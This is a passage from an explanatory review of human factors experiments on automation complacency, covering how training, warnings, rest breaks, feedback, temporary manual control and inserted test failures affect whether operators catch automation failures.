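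Job experience may also make people less likely to notice automation failures. A pilot or controller with thousands of hours has mostly seen the automation work, and that kind of experience lowered detection from session to session in Bailey and Scerbo's experiment. In Metzger and Parasuraman's eye-movement study, experience did not keep air traffic controllers from missing failures.

### Longer practice

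Practice can make people better at detecting a signal. At the 1961 vigilance symposium, one researcher reported that people made more correct detections and fewer false reports from one day to the next. He thought they had become stricter about what to report. Broadbent corrected him, explaining that stricter observers would have made fewer correct detections as well as fewer false reports, and that practice had made the signals easier to tell from non-signals.

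In the gauge task, people with only the gauges to watch catch almost every failure. Seeing the signal is therefore not the main difficulty, and longer practice has less to improve. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman compared 30 and 60 minutes of practice in which people did all three tasks by hand. At the task's usual rate, the shorter session would have included 48 malfunctions and the longer one 96. The extra half hour did not reduce complacency, and people still did worse when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied.

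Practicing with the automation switched on did not help much either. Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, gave 80 nonpilots either 30 or 60 minutes of it. Everyone then did the three tasks for an hour, with automated gauges that were either 87.5% reliable throughout or switched between 87.5% and 56.25%. This is the share of the automation's failures that each group of 20 detected:

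| Practice with the automation | Constant reliability | Variable reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 39.2% | 59.0% |
| 60 minutes | 42.5% | 59.2% |

Averaged over both kinds of reliability, the longer practice raised detection by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 8 points worse to about 11 points better. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from the extra half hour but not a modest one. It also cannot show the effect of the first half hour, because every participant had it.

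People who had the longer practice responded faster to the failures they caught. The researchers also reported better fuel management, although their statistic for it (3.88) falls just short of the value needed for significance at the 5% level (about 3.97). Tracking did not improve.

The same figures give a more precise estimate of how much variable reliability helps. The gap was 18 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 28, compared with 49 points in the smaller 1993 experiment.

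Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, extended the comparison to 120 nonpilots, who had 30 or 60 minutes of practice with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. Participants were more complacent when reliability was constantly high. In summarizing their main results, the researchers mention no benefit from the longer training.

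All these experiments tested people on the kind of gauge failure they had practiced with, so longer practice did not reliably raise detection even of a familiar failure. One possible reason is that people who practice for an hour with mostly reliable automation also learn that the gauges seldom need attention. That cannot explain why extra manual practice did not help, but people do not learn from manual practice how often they will need to intervene when the automation is running.

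### Practice in dividing attention

If people miss failures because they give the automated task too little attention, a trainer might do better to teach them how to divide their attention among tasks. In variable-priority training, people do several tasks at once while the trainer changes which one matters most. A trainee might prioritize the gauges for a few minutes, then tracking, then fuel, and so learn how much each task suffers when the others get more attention.

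Metzger, Duley, Abbas and Parasuraman applied this to automation complacency in 2000 and recorded eye movements as well as performance. They found a trend toward better monitoring, but it was not statistically reliable.

Training in flexible attention still suits the problem in the gauge task better than extra practice does. Experimenters usually tell participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel once the gauges are automatic. Singh, Singh and Saha told people to attend only to those two tasks, but also held them responsible for any gauge failure. Participants who closely followed the instruction to ignore the gauges would do badly at detecting those failures. The training has to overcome such instructions as well as any trust in the machine. The improvement was uncertain even for the failures in the experiment itself, so it gives no reason to expect a gain on unfamiliar ones.

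### Being warned and seeing it fail

Warning people that the automation can fail is easy, and almost all the experiments that found poor monitoring, including those of 1993, gave participants this warning.

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin tested whether seeing failures during training works better than hearing about them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) used the simulated spacecraft life support system, in which an aid raises an alarm when something breaks and proposes a diagnosis. Twenty-four engineering students took part, and the researchers excluded one for not following the procedure. They spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned them all that it could fail and that they should check it.

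Half of the students then practiced with an aid that handled all ten training faults correctly. For the other half, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten. To make sure these students knew about the two misses, the experimenters had them record every fault they found and went over the records with them after each 20-minute unit.

In the 100-minute test, the aid correctly handled nine faults and then missed the tenth. It missed another soon afterwards and finally gave a wrong diagnosis. A student who did not react before the cabin's condition became extreme counted as having overlooked the fault.

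| | Warned only | Warned and shown two misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the aid's first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the aid's second miss | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The last two rows give the average for all the students because the groups hardly differed. The groups were small, and the 80% and 18% probably stand for 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, but chance would not normally produce a difference that large.

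Students who had seen the aid miss faults during training kept a closer watch when it was silent and caught more of the faults it missed. They were no better at spotting a wrong diagnosis, a type of failure they had not met in training.

After a single miss, the rate of overlooked faults among students who had only been warned fell from 80% to 22%, about as low as that of the students with training. Training of this kind lets people experience their first failure where it does no harm. For an operator whose system fails once every few years, that could determine whether they catch a dangerous fault.

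The group that looked at the readings more often caught more of the faults the automation missed, as expected if looking more often helps people catch them. But the students who caught the first such fault had not looked significantly more often than those who overlooked it. With so few students, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real link.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had run the opposite experiment, also published in 2008, in which the aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during training. These students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that the aid could fail, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. Their checking was still incomplete, and 21% of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis at the end. About three quarters did so in the experiment with missed alarms. The researchers did not explain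 why two experiments with similar equipment gave such different rates.

Together, the two experiments suggest that people judge an aid's functions separately, although Muir and Moray's participants did not do so for functions of the same component. Bahner and colleagues consider this separation desirable, since an operator should not abandon a good diagnosis because the alarm is poor. But it means trainers have to demonstrate a failure of every important function. They can demonstrate only the failures someone has thought of, but people are kept in charge partly to handle unforeseen ones.

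The effect of seeing a failure lasts at least as long as an experiment. In the later Berlin experiment with 88 students, one wrong diagnosis at the start led to more thorough checking for the whole two hours, but the final test again used the type of failure the students had already seen. None of these experiments tested people weeks later.

#### What instructions can do

Specific instructions have sometimes helped, as in the air traffic control experiment by Bowden and colleagues. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Like the training in Berlin, it helped people question an aid's advice but not notice problems the aid missed. Skitka and colleagues also found that two people working together did no better than one working alone.

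Even people who check an aid's diagnoses as instructed can miss its errors. In the first experiment that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, 56 students did the spacecraft task by hand or with one of three aids. Students with an aid opened more than 90% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis before accepting it. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it, and 11 of them had opened every reading that would have exposed the error.

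Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on the readings that contradicted it, while those who missed it went through these readings as quickly as normal ones. Their checking had apparently become routine, so training them to open more readings would not have helped.

The students also skipped checks that took effort. They did almost all the checks for simple faults but a smaller share for complex ones, which required them to operate part of the system and watch how it responded. Students whose aid carried out the repair itself were the most likely to skip these steps.

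### Rest breaks and feedback

Changes to the task, such as rest breaks, might help operators notice any kind of failure, whereas training requires choosing which failures to teach. In Norman Mackworth's Clock Test, half an hour's rest was enough to restore detection. *The vigilance decrement* reports that feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline, as the telephone call did, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Since the call had also urged attentiveness, its benefit probably came more from the interruption than from the message.

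Shorter breaks can work too. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, people watched a clock-like dial for double jumps and pressed buttons when a light occasionally flashed. Without breaks, they detected fewer jumps and responded more slowly to the flashes as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes made both declines much smaller. The same year, McCormack found that a break 40 minutes into a watch shortened response times, and a longer break shortened them more.

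If nobody takes over during a break, the operator can miss faults that begin and end in that time. With Jenkins's schedule of a half-minute break in every five minutes, this would happen to about one ten-second fault in 15. Any fault lasting more than 30 seconds would still be there when the operator returned, so the schedule has almost no drawback for faults that develop slowly. Mackworth's schedule, which alternates half an hour of work with half an hour of rest, would need a second operator, or the display would go unwatched half the time.

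These results come from people watching a single dull display. An operator doing three tasks at once already changes activity every few seconds, and misses seem to come more from neglecting one task than from monotony, so a rest may not restore detection as fully for that operator. When Singh, Singh and Saha gave people two half-hour sessions, detection in the constant-reliability groups was lower in the second.

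The evidence on feedback is also mixed. Mackworth's participants improved when they learned how they were doing, but the Indian group found that feedback had no effect on detection in the gauge task. The review describes this feedback only as "successful" or "failure" feedback, which may have been too general to act on. People told they had done well said the task took less effort, while those told they had failed rated the demands of performing well more highly but caught no more failures.

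In the Berlin training, the experimenters gave students what seems to be a more useful kind of feedback by telling them exactly which faults the aid had missed. The ordinary gauge task does not include this feedback, and at work there may be no one who knows what an operator has missed.

Mackworth and Jenkins used the same signal throughout each watch, so their results concern familiar signals. Rest does not teach people about a particular signal, so it could plausibly help them detect an unfamiliar one too, but these experiments did not test that.

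### Giving the task back for ten minutes

Another way to change the task is to let people occasionally do the automated part by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried this with the three MATB tasks. The experiment lasted three half-hour sessions, and the gauge automation was 87.5% reliable throughout.

In one group, everyone took over the gauges from the computer for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had detected less than 55% of failures so far did so. A tone and an on-screen message gave 30 seconds' notice, and another warning came before the automation resumed. For the remaining participants, the gauges stayed automatic throughout.

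Every group detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then worked manually for ten minutes, and both caught significantly more failures afterwards. The improvement lasted through the remaining 40 minutes with the automation back on. The experiment ended there, so it does not show how long the benefit would have lasted.

An extra half hour of manual practice before the automation started had no such effect. The timing of the practice may explain the difference. People who take over the gauges after 40 minutes have begun to ignore them, and then learn that they still go wrong often. People who practice beforehand learn the same thing, but the automation's good record later outweighs it.

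Part of the gain could also come from a change in expectations, like the one that carries over from training with frequent signals. People had 16 malfunctions to catch in ten minutes during the manual period, but only two before it. An error-minimizing observer who kept the criterion suited to 16 malfunctions after the automation came back would detect 91% of failures instead of 79% when d′ is 4, and 73% instead of 46% when d′ is 3. Expectation alone could therefore produce a sizeable improvement, but if it were the main cause, false alarms should also have risen.

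In this experiment, people had worked by hand on the same kind of gauge fault that the automation later missed, so the result shows better detection of a familiar failure. Ten minutes of reading gauges might not help someone notice that an autopilot had changed modes.

#### Choosing when to hand it back

The 55% rule also shows how hard it is to judge an individual from a few failures. At 87.5% reliability, each person saw only eight failures in the first 40 minutes, so the computer intervened if they caught four or fewer. Suppose one person would catch 70% of failures in the long run and another 40%. By chance, the better monitor would fall below 55% about 19% of the time, and the poorer one would score above it about 17% of the time. Giving everyone the manual period avoids these mistakes, and ten unnecessary minutes of manual work do little harm.

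Some researchers have tried to read the operator's state from brain signals instead. In Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, 40 students managed resources and watched for automation failures, while a tracking task changed between automatic and manual control. For half of them, the computer made the change according to an index of engagement calculated from electrical activity recorded at the scalp:

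engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Alpha, beta and theta are the strengths of brain rhythms in three frequency ranges, and researchers take a higher index to mean that a person is more engaged. Each of the other students received the same sequence of changes as a partner in the first group, regardless of the student's own brain activity. This comparison separates the effect of matching the changes to a person's state from the effect of having changes at all.

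Matching the changes to brain activity did not significantly affect any measure of performance, including failure detection, but students with high scores for complacency potential understood the state of the system better when the changes followed their own brain activity. In a second experiment, students who could press a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds managed resources less well and reported a higher workload than partners who had no control over the changes.

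This may have helped detection less than the 1996 experiment did because Bailey and colleagues switched control of the tracking task, so participants never took over the task they were supposed to monitor. Reducing workload can help a little. In the Navy experiment, people responded faster to the gauges while the computer did another task. Kaber and Riley also found in 1999 that people monitored a second task better when a system adjusted the automation to their workload. But people have to look at the gauges to work them by hand, while freeing them from tracking only gives them the chance to look.

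The Berlin experiments support the view that people keep the skills they continue to use. In the experiment with three aids, all the students worked by hand in the first and last blocks. Those whose aid only diagnosed faults, or listed the repair steps for them to carry out, controlled the damaged system better in the last block than in the first. Students whose aid carried out the repairs did not improve in the same way. All the groups kept their skill at diagnosis. Leaving part of the work to the operator can preserve the skill for that part, but it did not protect the students from wrong advice, which they followed about equally often with all three aids.

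### Inserting test failures

Returning a task to manual control is only an option when the operator can do it safely by hand. The alternative is to leave the automation running and add artificial failures for the operator to catch. Airports do this with baggage screeners, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags and afterwards shows the screeners whether they found them.

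Inserting test failures combines several measures that have worked separately. It makes signals more frequent and allows exact feedback, because the computer has a record of each failure it inserts. The best laboratory evidence comes from Jeremy Wolfe's simulated luggage searches, which included short periods of common targets with feedback. Those periods temporarily replaced the ordinary task, so they resemble brief training more than hidden tests spread through the work.

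A calculation suggests that occasional test failures could help operators detect real ones. Suppose that a real failure occurs once in 80 hours and the computer adds a test failure every half hour. An error-minimizing observer who cannot tell the two apart and has a d′ of 4 would detect 64% of failures, compared with 18% without the tests. With a d′ of 3, detection would rise from 1% to 24%. If each failure shows on the gauges for ten seconds, about one look in 180 would find one, compared with one in 28,800 without the tests.

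The tests must be frequent enough to change what people expect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe wanted to measure detection rather than improve it, so they deliberately added too few cancers to a hospital's mammograms to change expectations. A safety program with equally infrequent tests would probably do little more than measure detection.

Test failures are still useful for measuring detection. Testing one operator every half hour would give 160 observations in two weeks, whereas real failures would give about 24 in a year. With 160 observations, a detection rate of 60% could be estimated to within about eight percentage points either way. This rate would apply to test failures when the operator knows that tests occur, and detection of real failures could be lower if they look different.

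This difference is the main weakness of the method. Designers can only create artificial faults that resemble something they have imagined, and the experiments in Berlin suggest that vigilance toward one kind of failure may not carry over to another. In the example, 160 of every 161 failures would be tests, so an operator could come to assume that any odd reading was a test and respond slowly to a real emergency. The airport software reduces this risk by telling the screener that a weapon was fictitious as soon as they respond, before anyone searches the bag. Similarly, a test in a cockpit or control room could end as soon as the operator reported it, so that any fault still showing would be real.
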